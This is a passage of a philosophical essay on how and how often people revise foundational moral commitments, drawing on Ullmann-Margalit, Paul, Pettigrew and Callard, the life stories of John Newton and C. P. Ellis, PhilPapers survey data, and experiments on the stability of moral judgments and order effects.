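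Ullmann-Margalit suspected that people sometimes exploit this difference. Opting is hard to face, so they may let one alternative come to seem inevitable, and then experience the decision as something that happened to them. A person's claim to have had no choice is therefore weak evidence that they had none. For example, a doctor who is tired of painful conversations has a motive to find the case for kindness overwhelming.

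She set aside decisions that mainly affect other people, such as a statesman's decision to go to war. That omission matters a great deal here because a change in the doctor's principles is a big decision in her own life, but her patients will also feel much of the result.

### Which values should judge the change?

On the standard account, a rational choice is the one that best serves a person's desires, given her beliefs. Ullmann-Margalit calls those beliefs and desires the person's "rationality base", and a big decision replaces that base. The person would therefore assess the change using values that it will remove.

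In a note to her later essay *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring once they had them. He eventually had a child, became boring in just the way he had feared, and was happy. He was now glad to have preferences that he had not wanted to acquire before the birth. She asks who is entitled to say whether he chose rightly.

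Ordinary learning doesn't raise this problem. If the doctor discovers that most patients guess their diagnosis anyway, she adjusts her other beliefs by rules she already accepts, and she could have worked out beforehand how she would respond. A big decision also need not disturb the general rules of rational choice. Ullmann-Margalit places the change between these two levels, in how a person comes to count something as evidence or as important at all. She compares it to the moment when the background of a picture becomes the figure. A person facing such a change can't work out beforehand how she will see things afterward.

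L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) arrives at a similar difficulty by way of ignorance. Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative Decisions*, set out her argument like this:

1. Some experiences, such as having a child, are the only way to find out what they are like, so a person can't know beforehand how she would value at least one outcome of her decision.
2. That value plays the central role in the decision.
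3. If she doesn't know the central value, she can't rank her options.
4. If she can't rank her options, her choice can't be rational.

Reuter and Messerli reject the second step. They imagine Mary, who is deciding whether to have a child and gives a weight of 0.4 to her partner's wishes, 0.35 to money and 0.25 to what being a parent would be like. Her partner very much wants a child (1 for having one, 0 for not), and their finances favour neither side (0.5 each). Leaving out the experience, having a child scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.575, and not having one scores 0.175. The experience can add at most 0.25 to either side. Even if it counted entirely against having a child, that option would still score higher, by 0.575 to 0.425, so Mary can rank her options without knowing what being a parent would be like. The experience could reverse the ranking only if she gave it more weight than her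 partner's wishes.

In their surveys, what an outcome would be like often played only a minor part in people's decisions. People relied mainly on the value of discovering a new experience only when deciding whether to become a vampire. What an outcome would be like probably plays an even smaller part in moral change, since someone who wonders whether doctors may lie, for example, is seldom asking how it would feel to believe that they may.

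But Mary's calculation uses her current weights, and a big decision may change them. This problem, raised by Ullmann-Margalit, bears on foundational commitments in a way that Paul's worry about ignorance does not. In *Transformative Choices*, Chang argues that the problem is less serious than it looks when a later event, such as a new job, transforms the person. She distinguishes these cases from choices that transform a person through the act of choosing. Kant's promise to oneself would be one such choice.

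The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes counting both a person's current values and those she would hold after a change. In Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I*, he gives the example of people whose values shift towards local ones after they move to another country. He treats someone facing such a choice rather like a group whose members disagree, and takes a weighted average of her different selves' values.

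Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. By her present values, the doctor rates staying where she is at 6 and moving to the hospital that hides bad news at 2. If she moved, she would come to share her colleagues' outlook and rate the move at 9. If she stayed, her values wouldn't change, so staying scores 6 whichever self we ask. With a weight of w on her present values and 1 − w on her future ones, moving scores

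2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w

which is more than 6 only if w is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. She should stay if her present values get at least that much weight.

This makes the disagreement tractable, but present and future units are as hard to compare as the units of rival moral theories. If we doubled the future units, moving would win at any w below 75 per cent. A more fervent convert might therefore get more say. The method also depends on the present self having definite values, and psychologists have found that people often make up their preferences when asked. *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents* (McCoy and Ullman 2019) describes an experiment about a professor's poetry reading. Researchers first asked some people whether they would pay $10 to attend, and others whether they would attend if paid $10. The first group thought better of the event. People's views on lying to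 the dying may be firmer than their views on poetry readings, but perhaps not by as much as they think.

Moral change raises a further difficulty because a future self can be corrupt. An opponent of slavery might inherit a plantation and foresee that running it would make him comfortable with owning people. I can't see why that comfort should count in favour of his running it. He could give it zero weight, but only by judging his future self by his present values, and then those values alone would decide the matter, without any need for averaging. His later approval would be no better as evidence. Pettigrew also discusses this problem for nudges, which governments use to gently steer people's choices.

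*Deciding to Opt* (2023), a chapter by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, suggests asking instead which choice would make the person's life better, counting pleasure, purpose and variety of experience. That is a sensible question about emigrating or divorcing, but the wrong one for the doctor, because she mostly wants to know what she owes to other people, and the answer may make her own life worse.

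### Growing into a value

The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks people usually come to new values gradually, rather than through the break between one outlook and another that Kant and Ullmann-Margalit both describe. In her book *Aspiration* (2018), she describes people who work towards valuing something they can't yet properly value. Her best-known example is a student in a music appreciation class who doesn't yet love symphonies. The student has some inkling that there is more in them than she can hear, so she keeps listening and relies on her teacher's judgment where her own falls short. Her understanding of why the music matters improves along the way, though this may take years.

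thiagovscoelho (2023), a blogger who summarized the book, reports Callard's conclusion that aspiration is a distinct kind of rational agency, which decision theory can't capture. Decision theory needs a fixed set of values to calculate with, and an aspirant is between sets. On this view the puzzle about old and new values comes from cramming a long process into a single moment of choice.

A medical student might come to value honesty in the same way, gradually and without needing a special event to mark the change. At first she tells patients the truth because her supervisor is standing beside her. Then she notices that some of them are relieved, and that families stop whispering in corridors. Ten years later she can see at once what is wrong with an evasive answer she would once have thought tactful.

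Kant would say that she has acquired good habits and may still have the wrong principle. I think Kant and Callard are each right about a different part of the change. A person either accepts an exceptionless rule or doesn't, and she can accept it in a single day. Understanding what the rule is for comes slowly, and Callard's account fits rather well with Kant's own remarks that we learn to love people by helping them. We would need life histories to find out whether real conversions are as sudden as the explosion Kant describes.

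Gradual growth can also go wrong. The planter's son, too, began with a partial grasp of his father's values and grew into them by acting on them under the guidance of people he respected. Ullmann-Margalit cites a study which found that lawbreakers had often turned to a life of crime step by step, without ever deciding to. From outside, aspiring and drifting can look the same for years. The aspirant has some idea of where she is going, so she can check whether she still wants to get there, but she has to stop now and then to do so.

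### What caution requires in practice

Ullmann-Margalit doubts that people take more care over a decision when more is at stake, though it seems natural to expect this. She had heard of evidence that people are more slapdash about big decisions than about ordinary ones, but she didn't know how good it was. Some people she asked thought it a mistake to reason about such decisions at all. Care also can't remove the main difficulty, since no amount of research will show a person what her new outlook will be like. It can help her get the facts right and test the change against whatever her old and new outlooks have in common. The doctor who is losing her faith, for example, can test the change against her concern for her patients, which she will have either way.

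Delay is useful only if the person does something with the time. McCoy and Ullman observe that people put off a big decision for a month when they could just as well make it today. They doubt that people do this because thinking about the decision is unpleasant, since most people in an earlier study of theirs enjoyed imagining outlandish, life-altering choices. They suggest that people hate to close off a possible future. Someone who waits for that reason will be no wiser at the end of the month, so a waiting period should have a task and a deadline. The doctor might wait until she has imagined applying her new view to three difficult patients.

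Ullmann-Margalit suggests breaking a big step into small reversible ones, as when a couple live together before marrying, or a professor teaches abroad for a term before accepting a chair there. *How people make life's biggest decisions* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2025) recommends much the same under the name "testing the waters". Psychologists built its framework from personal narratives, books, online forums and news articles, and were still testing it.

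Trying out a new moral view before fully acting on it can be worthwhile if the trial is likely enough to reveal a mistake, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a doctor has become a utilitarian and thinks she should sell her house, give the money away and leave medicine for better-paid work. She puts the chance that she is right at 70 per cent. Acting at once would gain 10 if she is right and lose 40 if she is wrong, so its expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5. Now suppose she first lives on half her salary for a year, which lowers the expected value by 1. If she is wrong, the year has a two-thirds chance of revealing it, and it would never put her off a correct view. Her chance of acting on a mistake falls to 10 per cent, and the expected value becomes 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 − 1 = 2. With these numbers, the plan is worthwhile as long as the trial has a more than even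 chance of revealing a mistake.

But the trial may change the person who has to judge it. If a year among like-minded friends would make her approve of the plan whether or not it was right, the trial exposes no mistakes. The expected value is then −6, worse than acting at once. She can guard against this by writing down beforehand what would count as a bad result and asking someone else to read the list at the end of the year.

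The choice of adviser matters for the same reason. The Max Planck framework suggests learning from people who have already faced the choice. When the choice is moral, those people judge it by the values they ended up with, and those who regretted the change may have since given up the new view. It would help to find someone who made the change and later reversed it, and someone sensible who never found the new view attractive. The framework's third suggestion, to choose whatever fits one's vision of an ideal self, is of little use here because adopting a new moral view changes that vision.

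| Safeguard | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time and care | Ullmann-Margalit states it as a natural expectation, then questions it | Waiting can become a way of not deciding |
| Small reversible steps | Ullmann-Margalit; Max Planck Institute for Human Development | The steps may change the person who judges them |
| Learning from people who made the change | Max Planck Institute for Human Development | They judge by their new values |
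| Asking people who don't share the new view | Inferred from the problem of changing values | They may have their own reasons for wanting her to stay as she is |
| Writing down in advance what would count as failure | Inferred from the same problem | Tests based on old values may reject a real improvement |
| No irreversible act at first | Inferred from the advice to take small steps | Other people may suffer during the wait |

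The weakness in the last row can be decisive, for example for a planter who has just come to believe that slavery is wrong. Freeing the people he enslaves may well be irreversible, but they also can't get back the years they lose while he waits. The rule against irreversible acts makes sense for one's own sacrifices and for new risks imposed on others, but it gives nobody a reason to delay stopping a harm.

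### What ceremony costs

Treating a change as momentous makes it harder to undo. Someone who has told her family and congregation that she has finally seen the moral truth will find it embarrassing to say a year later that she was wrong. Converts who think of their old lives as wicked may also stop listening to anyone who still lives that way, including the people best placed to point out a mistake. Friends who tolerate changes of mind, as Plakias would like, can make it less embarrassing to go back.

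Ceremony also discourages people from reviewing their moral commitments. In the simple model of reviews, if solemnity raised the burden of a review from 1 to 4, the best interval between reviews would double from about 14 to 28 years, and the expected yearly loss would double from about 0.14 to 0.28.

A heavy procedure also does nothing about changes that never look like events. When the doctor slides into vagueness over twenty years, no step is large enough to call for advice or a waiting period. The procedure may even encourage this. If Ullmann-Margalit is right that people escape from big decisions by pretending they are small, the more a doctor must go through before openly relaxing her rule, the more tempted she will be to relax it one phrase at a time. Ullmann-Margalit regards some drifting as self-deception that an informed spectator could see through. The doctor can be her own spectator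 to some extent if she keeps records. Since her memory of what she used to believe may also have drifted, she could compare the letters she wrote to patients ten years ago with the ones she wrote this month.

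## How often people change: life histories and repeated surveys

Deep moral change only partly resembles the explosion Kant expected it to be. The English slave trader John Newton had a sudden religious conversion, but he kept trading in slaves for another six years.

### Three lives

In March 1748 a storm in the Atlantic nearly sank the ship carrying Newton, a 22-year-old sailor notorious for blasphemy. He prayed for mercy while he worked the pumps, and he kept the anniversary for the rest of his life. He later wrote that he did not become a believer in the full sense until a good while afterwards, so even this conversion was gradual. Over the next six years he made one voyage as mate of a slave ship and three as captain. When he discovered that his captives were planning a revolt, he thanked Providence in his log and put boys in thumbscrews to make them confess.

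Newton gave up sailing in 1754 because of a seizure, and had no moral objection to the slave trade at the time. He became a clergyman in 1764. In the autobiography he published that year, he said he had never had "the least scruple" about whether the trade was lawful, though he had disliked working with chains and had prayed for a more humane occupation. He published his attack on the trade, *Thoughts upon the African Slave Trade*, in January 1788, when he was 62. By then William Wilberforce had asked him for advice and a national campaign for abolition had begun. Newton now called the trade a business "at which my heart now shudders", and he gave evidence against it to Parliament.

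Newton's foundational commitments changed in 1748, the year of the storm, but his view of slavery did not. By the time of the pamphlet, almost forty years later, he had changed his view of slavery while keeping the same foundation. He seems to have applied an old principle to a case he had never considered under it. He wrote that no friend had ever suggested to him that the trade was wrong. His captives had objected as forcefully as they could, but he had treated their revolt as a danger to his ship. Reviewing his commitments whenever someone complained would therefore not have helped him unless he had also counted the captives as people whose complaints mattered.

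C. P. Ellis changed much faster. He was a poor white man in Durham, North Carolina, and by 1971 he led the local Ku Klux Klan. That July the city held ten days of public meetings about desegregating its schools, and the organizer persuaded Ellis to co-chair them with Ann Atwater, a Black civil rights activist whom he hated. They discovered that both families' children were being tormented because Ellis and Atwater were working together. On the last night Ellis tore up his Klan card in front of the audience.

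Ellis told the oral historian Studs Terkel, in an interview published in 1980, that his doubts had begun earlier. Local politicians who welcomed the Klan's help by telephone would cross the street to avoid him, and he had started to think they were using him. He stayed loyal to poor working people throughout. He had blamed Black people for their troubles, but came to think that poor people of both races had the same ones. He later became a union organizer, representing many Black workers, and he and Atwater stayed friends until he died in 2005. Because he lost most of his old friends, his change passes Shields's test for sincerity better than most conversions do.

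Joel Marks, a philosophy professor in Connecticut and then a follower of Kant, changed his metaethics. In 2010 he announced in his regular ethics column for *Philosophy Now* that he no longer believed in morality, and he told the story again in *The New York Times* the next year. A friend had compared God to the beauty of a sunset, which is in the viewer's response rather than in the sky. Marks, an atheist, thought he could accept a God of that kind. Then it struck him that the wrongness of a lie might also be in people's response to it rather than in the lie itself.

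Marks experienced this as a sudden revelation, though he spent several years and more than one book working out what followed from it. He remained an atheist and still opposed the way people treat animals. He stopped telling people that eating meat was wrong and instead described what happens to the animals, hoping his listeners would come to share his feelings. He reported that giving up morality made less practical difference than one might expect, which roughly fits Yudkowsky's advice about lines of retreat. But he is only one person, and he was judging his own behaviour.

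### What life stories leave out

People still tell these three stories because they are striking and, in Newton's and Ellis's cases, because most readers today approve of the views the two men came to hold. Someone who drifted into the Klan over the same years would be less likely to have a biographer. So we can't tell from these stories how common such changes are, or whether changes in foundational commitments are usually improvements.

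Life histories can't establish causes either. To know whether working with Atwater changed Ellis, we would need to know how many other Klansmen worked closely with Black activists and stayed in the Klan. Similarly, other slave captains prayed in storms as Newton did, and we would need to know how many of them never turned against the trade.

All three men also told their stories afterwards. People tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. In a 1973 experiment, George Goethals and Richard Reckman changed high-school students' opinions about school busing through a group discussion, and many of the students then misremembered their original opinion as the new one. A person who tells a conversion story is tempted to do the opposite, exaggerating how bad they used to be and how sharply they changed. Newton's account is unusually easy to check because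 his ship's logs survive, and they support his claim that he had felt no scruple. Few people leave such records, so estimating how often people change requires asking the same people at different times.

### The same philosophers, eleven years apart

Moral philosophers are a useful group to ask because they know the theories and often hear objections to them. Robert Hanna claims in *Can Philosophers Change Their Minds?*, published by Against Professional Philosophy, that as many as 99 per cent of academic philosophers never change their fundamental views after finishing their doctorates. He blames career pressures, since young philosophers get jobs, tenure and promotion by publishing in one declared specialism, and moving to another can take years of retraining. He gives the example of a student who planned to return to Hegel after getting tenure and never did. Hanna's figure is based on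 35 years of personal impressions, but there is now some better evidence.

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports the results of the PhilPapers Survey, which asked professional philosophers for their views in 2009 and 2020. It gives separate figures for people who answered both times. Those percentages are consistent with a group of 337, a little over a third of the 931 philosophers in the first survey. The table shows the percentage who accepted or leaned towards each view and no rival view.

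| View | 2009 | 2020 | Change | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 54.9 | 56.4 | +1.5 | +2.2 |
| Moral anti-realism | 30.6 | 27.6 | −3.0 | −2.2 |
| Cognitivism | 69.1 | 62.9 | −6.2 | −4.2 |
| Non-cognitivism | 16.6 | 18.7 | +2.1 | +4.2 |
| Consequentialism | 29.4 | 23.7 | −5.7 | −4.0 |
| Deontology | 22.8 | 20.8 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Virtue ethics | 16.0 | 18.7 | +2.7 | +4.4 |

(Cognitivism is the view that moral judgments are beliefs, which can be true or false. Consequentialism is the family of theories, including utilitarianism, that judge acts by their results. Deontology gives duties priority over results, and virtue ethics starts from good character.)

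The last column, swing, shows how each view's support changed relative to the average for all the views on offer. This corrects for the increase in people choosing "other" in 2020, which lowered the figures for several views at once. In 2009 the three moral theories averaged 22.7 per cent, and consequentialism was 6.7 points above that. In 2020 the average was 21.1 per cent, and consequentialism was only 2.6 points above it, a swing of −4.0. Deontology lost two points of support, but its swing was close to zero because its rivals, taken together, lost support too.

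Bourget and Chalmers found that most swings among the same people were under 2 per cent, and they think this tends to confirm the common impression that philosophers don't often change their views. That is true of philosophy as a whole, though only just, since 37 of the 67 answers in their table swung by less than 2 points. In ethics it is not true. The table has five questions about morality with eleven possible answers, and only three of those answers swung by less than 2 points. The largest swing on any subject was on the trolley problem, where the share who would leave the trolley to kill five people rose from 6.2 to 10.7 per cent. (Answers to that question also depend on which question comes before it.)

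But we can learn little about individuals from even these figures, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Realism went from 185 supporters to 190, anti-realism from 103 to 93, and "other" from 49 to 54. Ten people changing their answers could produce those totals, but so could 299, if 147 realists abandoned realism and 152 other people took it up. So anywhere from 3 to 89 per cent of the group could have changed their answer about moral realism. The true figure is surely much nearer the bottom of that range, but the net figures alone don't establish that.

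Someone with the individual answers could settle the matter. Bourget mentioned in the comments on Daily Nous' *What Philosophers Believe* that respondents could make their views public. But those who did may be unusually proud of their consistency or of their willingness to change.

The survey form also changed. In 2009 a philosopher who liked more than one moral theory could only tick a box for accepting several. In 2020 she could accept or reject each theory separately, and about 15 per cent of all respondents gave a combined answer on moral theory. PhilPeople, the website that hosts the results, leaves combined answers out of its comparisons because the earlier form offered so few ways of giving them. A philosopher who ticked only consequentialism in 2009, and added virtue ethics in 2020 because the new form made it easy, is therefore counted as having left consequentialism even if her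 views never changed. Consequentialism had 19 fewer supporters in 2020 and "other" had 17 more, so the new form could explain a large part of the decline. It could also explain part of cognitivism's decline, since cognitivism lost 21 supporters on balance and non-cognitivism gained only seven of them.

The balance of opinion in a profession can also shift without individual members changing their minds. Externalists about moral motivation think a person can sincerely judge an act to be right and feel no motivation to do it, which internalists deny. Between 2009 and 2020, opinion in leading departments shifted 4.4 points towards externalism, enough to make it the more popular view. Among people who answered both surveys, there was no net shift. Across the survey as a whole, Bourget and Chalmers attribute much of the difference between departmental and individual shifts to younger philosophers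 who had not taken part in 2009.

None of this refutes Hanna, who counts only changes in a philosopher's whole worldview or conception of philosophy and allows that many philosophers occasionally change particular theories. On his definition, a consequentialist who became a Kantian might not have changed her mind at all. But she has changed a foundational commitment if a theory is foundational when many other moral judgments depend on it.

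### The same dilemma a week later

Researchers comparing surveys taken eleven years apart can't tell a considered change from a passing mood unless they know how much people's answers vary when hardly anything has happened. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, observes that people often treat stability as a characteristic feature of moral judgment, but few researchers had tested whether moral judgments are stable.

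Paul Rehren and the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong tested how stable moral judgments are, using six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants, nearly all British, rated each sacrifice from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), then did so again 6 to 8 days later. The researchers changed the characters' names to make the stories harder to recognize. Of 461 people who started, 288 completed both rounds and passed the attention checks.

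On average, people changed their rating of a dilemma 49 per cent of the time, and moved by nearly two points on a seven-point scale when they did. Many of these changes were only in strength. But in 14 per cent of cases people crossed the midpoint, reversing their view on whether the agent should make the sacrifice. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, so they weren't mostly small shifts around the middle.

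The reversals were spread across many people, with 54 per cent reversing on at least one of the six dilemmas. If everyone had a 14 per cent chance of reversing on each dilemma, independently of the others, about 60 per cent would have reversed at least once.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong then considered two explanations for why people's ratings changed, and found little support for either. The first was that such dilemmas are unusually hard, since their inventors designed them to set moral concerns against each other. But the correlation between the two sets of ratings averaged 0.66, about the same as other researchers had found for questionnaires about more ordinary moral matters. The second was that people felt surer the second time and answered more strongly. But when people changed their rating and stayed on the same side, it became more extreme only 45 per cent of the time.

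Most of the changes do not seem to have come from people thinking about the dilemmas during the week and finding good reasons to change their minds. The researchers invited everyone back for a third round, again after 6 to 8 days, and 241 people gave usable answers. People who had changed their rating of a dilemma once were more likely to change it again (the odds were about three times as high), whereas someone who had found a good reason to change should keep the new view. Scores for open-minded thinking did not predict who would change. When asked, 16 per cent of participants said they had changed their minds about at least one dilemma after thinking or talking about it, but those people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes.

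The evidence against this explanation is suggestive but not decisive, because people are poor judges of why they answer as they do, and a person might find a good reason one week and a better opposing one the next. Still, most of the changes look like wavering by people who had never settled the question. The researchers couldn't rule out carelessness, since nobody's life depended on the answers. They also did not test whether tiredness, mood or surroundings made the difference, though these vary somewhat from one session to the next.

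These weekly reversals cannot be lasting changes that accumulate. If everyone had a 14 per cent chance each week of switching sides and staying there until the next switch, the probability that a person was on her original side after ten weeks would be (1 + 0.72¹⁰)/2, or about 52 per cent. Her first answer would barely predict her current one. In studies over longer periods, people's answers are far more stable than that.

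### Moral foundations and personal values

Most of those studies report a stability coefficient, which is the correlation between people's scores at two times. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 if earlier scores don't predict later ones. It doesn't measure changes that everyone shares, so if everyone in a country became one point more tolerant, the coefficient would still be 1.

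Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped to develop, holds that people's moral judgments develop from innate concerns about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. These foundations are psychological sensitivities, which people can have without adopting them as principles. In 2011 the theory's developers reported test-retest coefficients between 0.68 and 0.82 for the five concerns when students answered their questionnaire twice, about five weeks apart. Another team later found lower figures, from 0.46 for fairness to 0.75 for purity.

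The political scientists Smith, Alford and colleagues studied a longer period in *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations*. They reasoned that if the theory is right, people's concerns should be fairly stable and partly inherited, and they tested this on Australian twins who answered questions around 2008 and again around 2010. Smith had expected to confirm the theory. He says in the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Study shakes foundation of morals’ role in political ideology* that "we drove ourselves bonkers looking at the data," but the team found little sign of stability or inheritance.

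According to a reply on the website of Haidt's book The Righteous Mind, the team used an improvised and very short set of questions in the first round and a better questionnaire in the second. A poor measure makes stable people look changeable. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by √(ρ₁ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures. Suppose, using invented figures, that the true stability over two years was 0.8, and the reliabilities were 0.3 for the short measure and 0.7 for the longer one. The observed correlation would be 0.8 × √0.21, or about 0.37, and most of the apparent change would come from the unreliable questions.

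The reply seems right that the data show nothing about stability. It is a weaker defense of the theory's claim that moral concerns come first and politics follows. Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019) argue in *Ideology Justifies Morality* that political beliefs predict people's moral foundations. If so, some people who think their politics follow from their moral principles have the order backwards. They might revise those principles fairly easily to suit a new party, but resist any revision that threatened their loyalty to the old one.

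Studies of personal values cover longer periods. Researchers usually ask people how important they find things like security, tradition, achievement, freedom and helping others. Taciano Milfont and colleagues (2016) followed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders for three years and found that people largely kept their positions relative to one another. Michele Vecchione and colleagues (2016) followed Italians in their twenties for eight years and found a good deal of stability even at that age, though the group's average priorities shifted as they settled into adult life.

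Shared events can also shift a whole population's priorities. Ella Daniel and colleagues (2022) had been surveying Australian adults since 2017, and average priorities hardly changed until the pandemic. In 2020 people began to care more about security and conformity and less about novelty and independence. Probably few of them deliberately reconsidered how much independence matters. This looks more like drift, even though it took months rather than decades, and a stability coefficient can miss this kind of change.

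A person's values differ somewhat from her moral commitments, since someone can care a great deal about security without believing in any principle about it. The sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) studied a wider range of 183 attitudes and habits, including views on moral questions, among Americans who answered the General Social Survey three times at two-year intervals. They used the third answer to distinguish real changes from wavering. Suppose a woman says in the first round that assisted suicide is wrong and in the second that it is acceptable. If she has really changed her mind, her second answer should predict her third better than her first does. If she has a settled but lukewarm view and answers a little differently each time, both answers should predict the third equally well.

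Across the 183 items, the results fitted settled views better. Most of the observed changes were temporary or were measurement errors. Lasting changes did happen, and were somewhat more common among younger people and on prominent public issues than on private matters. People's answers vary a great deal from one occasion to the next, while their underlying views change slowly. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found the same pattern over about two weeks, although the intervals between rounds in this study were a hundred times longer.

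### From how often people change to how often they should

A low rate of change can't show that people are right to change rarely. Slave captains of John Newton's generation gave up their view of the trade very slowly, and surveying them in 1752 and again in 1763 would probably have produced high stability coefficients.

We also can't tell from a rate of change how often people reconsider. Suppose, ignoring the changes to the form, that 19 of the 99 consequentialists in the PhilPapers group gave up consequentialism and nobody replaced them. All 99 might have reviewed their theory every year, with about a 1.9 per cent chance of dropping it each time, or once in eleven years, with a 19 per cent chance. Surveys record only the combined result of how often people review their views and how easily they are persuaded, so we can't use them to decide which of the two anyone should alter.

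Rates of change are more informative when considered alongside disagreement. In 2020, 56.4 per cent of the philosophers who answered both surveys accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 27.6 per cent accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. The two groups can't both be right, so at least 27.6 per cent of these experts were mistaken about what morality is. Even if the anti-realists are the mistaken group, and everyone who left it was correcting an error, at its net decline of three points in eleven years the group would take about a century to disappear. Evidently a philosopher can hear good arguments for a whole career without correcting a mistake this large. That gives her some reason to be less sure of her own view, but not to change it more often, because switching sides at random would correct nothing.

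The figures for wavering are more useful in practice. Suppose that each person has a settled view about a dilemma and answers against it by accident with probability e. Two answers a week apart will then disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), which equals 14 per cent when e is about 7.6 per cent. If the doctor asks herself on three separate occasions and goes with the majority, the chance that she contradicts her own settled view falls to 3e²(1 − e) + e³, or about 1.6 per cent. The improvement would be smaller for the cases she finds hardest, where accidents are more likely. The precaution still takes little effort, and it could keep her from revising her rule against deceit because of a judgment about one patient that she would not make again a week later.

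Asking again only guards her against answering inconsistently. Newton could have asked himself about the slave trade every week for the six years after the storm and given the same answer each time.

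## Experiments on moral revision and its effects

Experiments can show what causes people to change a moral view, which life stories and surveys seldom can. Experimenters randomly assign people to read different texts, so if the groups then answer questions differently, the reading is probably the reason. Most of these experiments last less than an hour, and few participants have much at stake.

### The order of the cases

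The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that the order in which trolley cases are presented affects people's judgments about them, even among professional philosophers. A doctor rethinking her rule against deceit will probably test it on particular patients, and the order in which she considers them may affect her conclusion, though it shouldn't.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested more than 300 philosophers, along with other academics and members of the public, on two cases about a runaway boxcar. In Switch, someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, and in Push, someone stops it by shoving a man in front of it. People who see Push first usually condemn it, and then tend to judge Switch harshly as well. People who see Switch first are more likely to accept it, but they still condemn pushing. Among the philosophers,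 73 per cent gave both acts the same rating when Push came first, compared with 54 per cent when Switch did. The order made almost as much difference among academics in other fields, at 71 and 55 per cent.

The order of the cases also affected whether participants endorsed a general principle. At the end, they said whether using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing a death as a side effect of saving them. The doctrine of double effect says it is, which would explain why pushing is worse than switching. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012), 62 per cent of philosophers accepted the doctrine after seeing Switch first, but only 46 per cent did after seeing Push first. When the order of a second pair of cases encouraged the same tendency, the figures were 70 and 28 per cent. Because the order was random, at least about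 42 per cent of these philosophers would have answered differently if they had seen the other order. Schwitzgebel concluded that many of them were choosing a principle to justify judgments they had already made.

### Looking for experts who don't shift

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then looked for conditions that would make the effect smaller. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to variants of the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others. Instead of Push, some participants saw Drop, a case in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim.

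The table shows the percentage who gave both acts the same rating.

| Group | Switch came first | Switch came second |
|---|---|---|
| All participants, Push and Switch | 24 | 45 |
| All participants, Drop and Switch | 46 | 70 |
| Professors specializing in ethics, either pair | 26 | 56 |
| Other philosophers, either pair | 42 | 52 |

Nothing reliably reduced the effect of order. Philosophers shifted about as much as other academics, and so did those who knew the cases well, claimed expertise in them or said they already had a stable opinion. The ethics specialists appear to shift most, but this comparison included only 99 of them, so that may be chance. Reflection changed people's answers but left them just as sensitive to the order. Of those who reflected, 39 per cent gave the two acts the same rating, compared with 54 per cent of the others.

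Wording mattered even more in another problem, in which a disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody, so both save 200 on average. When the options were worded in terms of deaths, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32 per cent when they were worded in terms of lives saved. The figures for other academics were 83 and 43 per cent.

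But the earlier effect on the doctrine of double effect did not recur. This time, 59 per cent of philosophers accepted it after seeing Switch first and 62 per cent after seeing it second. For the whole group, the margin of error rules out a shift as large as the original 16 points, although only 66 philosophers took the version closest to the original. Philosophers who had seen Drop were, however, more likely than those who had seen Push (32 per cent against 22) to accept a different principle, that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming them impersonally. The evidence that irrelevant features affect judgments about cases is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they affect the principles people accept.

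The philosopher Regina Rini questioned whether the 2012 experiment had tested expertise. She argued that someone who has taught the trolley problem for years should remember her answer, so those who shifted probably had no settled answer. That would be harmless if they knew it and didn't base theories on such judgments. Buckwalter (2018), in *Comment on “How not to test for philosophical expertise”*, replied that Rini had no evidence for her premises. The later experiment also counts against her, since the 40 per cent of philosophers who claimed a stable opinion on the trolley problem gave answers no steadier than the others' answers. Rini has answered that people may call their opinions stable because it sounds unprofessional to admit otherwise. She may be right, but then philosophers' own reports of which judgments are settled aren't a good guide to which ones can support a theory.

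Another possibility is that people learn from the first case. Someone who has just read about Push may notice for the first time that flipping the switch also kills a man. That would be a good reason to judge Switch more harshly, but professors of ethics very likely knew it already.

Other researchers have since confirmed the order effects among philosophers, according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?* (2023) discusses a study of how judgments change with philosophical training. That study also found no sign of a general skill, and all the changes it detected were in particular areas of philosophy.

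### Do moral theories shift too?

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey, completed by 1,785 philosophers, provides a larger test. Among respondents who gave a definite answer, 77.5 per cent of those who had already seen the footbridge case (the survey's version of Push) would divert the trolley, compared with 89.2 per cent of those who had not. One table in the paper swaps these two figures, but the text and a second table imply the order given here. In the second table, among philosophers who saw the footbridge case first, 67.1 per cent of those who wouldn't push the man would divert the trolley, compared with 98.5 per cent of those who would push him. About three-quarters wouldn't push, so the overall figure must be near 0.75 × 67.1 + 0.25 × 98.5, or 75 per cent, which is much closer to 77.5 than to 89.2.

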